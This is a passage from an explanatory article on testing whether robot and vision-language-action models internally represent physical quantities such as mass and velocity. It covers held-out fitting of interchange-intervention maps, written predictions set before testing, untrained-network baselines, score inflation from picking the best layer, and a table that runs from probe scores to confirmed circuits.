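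Another reply is to fit the map on one dataset and test it on another. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their nonlinear map had low IIA. For collisions, a researcher could fit the map on balls of 1 to 3 kg on a wooden floor, freeze it, and test it on new combinations of mass and speed on a tiled floor. Testing it on heavier balls would be stricter, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent mass correctly only within its training range.

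It also helps to write down the formula, the layer, the number of coordinates and the tolerance before running any swaps. Otherwise, someone who tries mass, momentum and the mass ratio at every layer will probably find something that fits. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and a written prediction such as "3 m/s, within 0.1" makes a claim falsifiable. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network then shows how much of the score the map could have achieved without anything the network learned.

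### Limits that better tests do not remove

Researchers choose which quantities to look for or, when they use autoencoders, how to interpret the features. Researchers who test only for mass might therefore report finding it when the model relies on a mixture of mass and friction. Mehta and Baviskar raised this possibility about their own readout.

Most of the evidence about mass and velocity also comes from simulated scenes with one or two objects on a plain floor. A network that represents one ball's velocity may not keep the velocities of five balls distinct. In a real kitchen, objects roll and tip and liquids slosh, and mass alone doesn't describe these motions.

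Researchers can study activations only in models whose weights they can access. The private models that companies run on their own robots may have different designs and much more training data, so results for OpenVLA or π0.5 may not apply to them.

Reporting the best score from many layers also inflates results. Suppose a plausibility probe is no better than chance at any of 40 layers and is tested on 100 clips at each. Its accuracies will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and if they were independent, the best would average about 61%. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying several noise levels and ways of averaging tokens increases it. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of scenes and reporting its score on another.

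### From a probe score to a confirmed circuit

The table applies these criteria to a claim about mass. Each row assumes that the evidence in the rows above it also holds.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Shortcut it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts mass on held-out clips | The activations contain something that goes with mass in scenes like these | The probe reads size, material or speed |
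| The probe still works when mass varies independently of appearance and push, and it beats probes on the input and on an untrained network | Training made mass, or something close to it, easier to read | The model ignores the signal, or the signal combines mass with friction |
| Removing the signal harms the output, while random changes of the same size do not, and probes for other quantities keep their readings | The model uses the signal in this task | The signal also carries a quantity nobody measured |
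| Correcting a wrong reading repairs a failed prediction or action | A wrong value for mass explains that failure | The correction makes up for a fault elsewhere in the network |
| Swaps change the output by the amount a formula predicted in advance, using a map fitted on other scenes | Part of the network plays the role of mass in that formula | Another variable, such as a mass ratio, fits all the tested cases |
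| A traced circuit computes the value from contact and predicts the results of interventions on new objects, masses and speeds | The model works out mass and applies the formula within the tested range | A different circuit does the same job, or the model relies on familiar cases outside that range |
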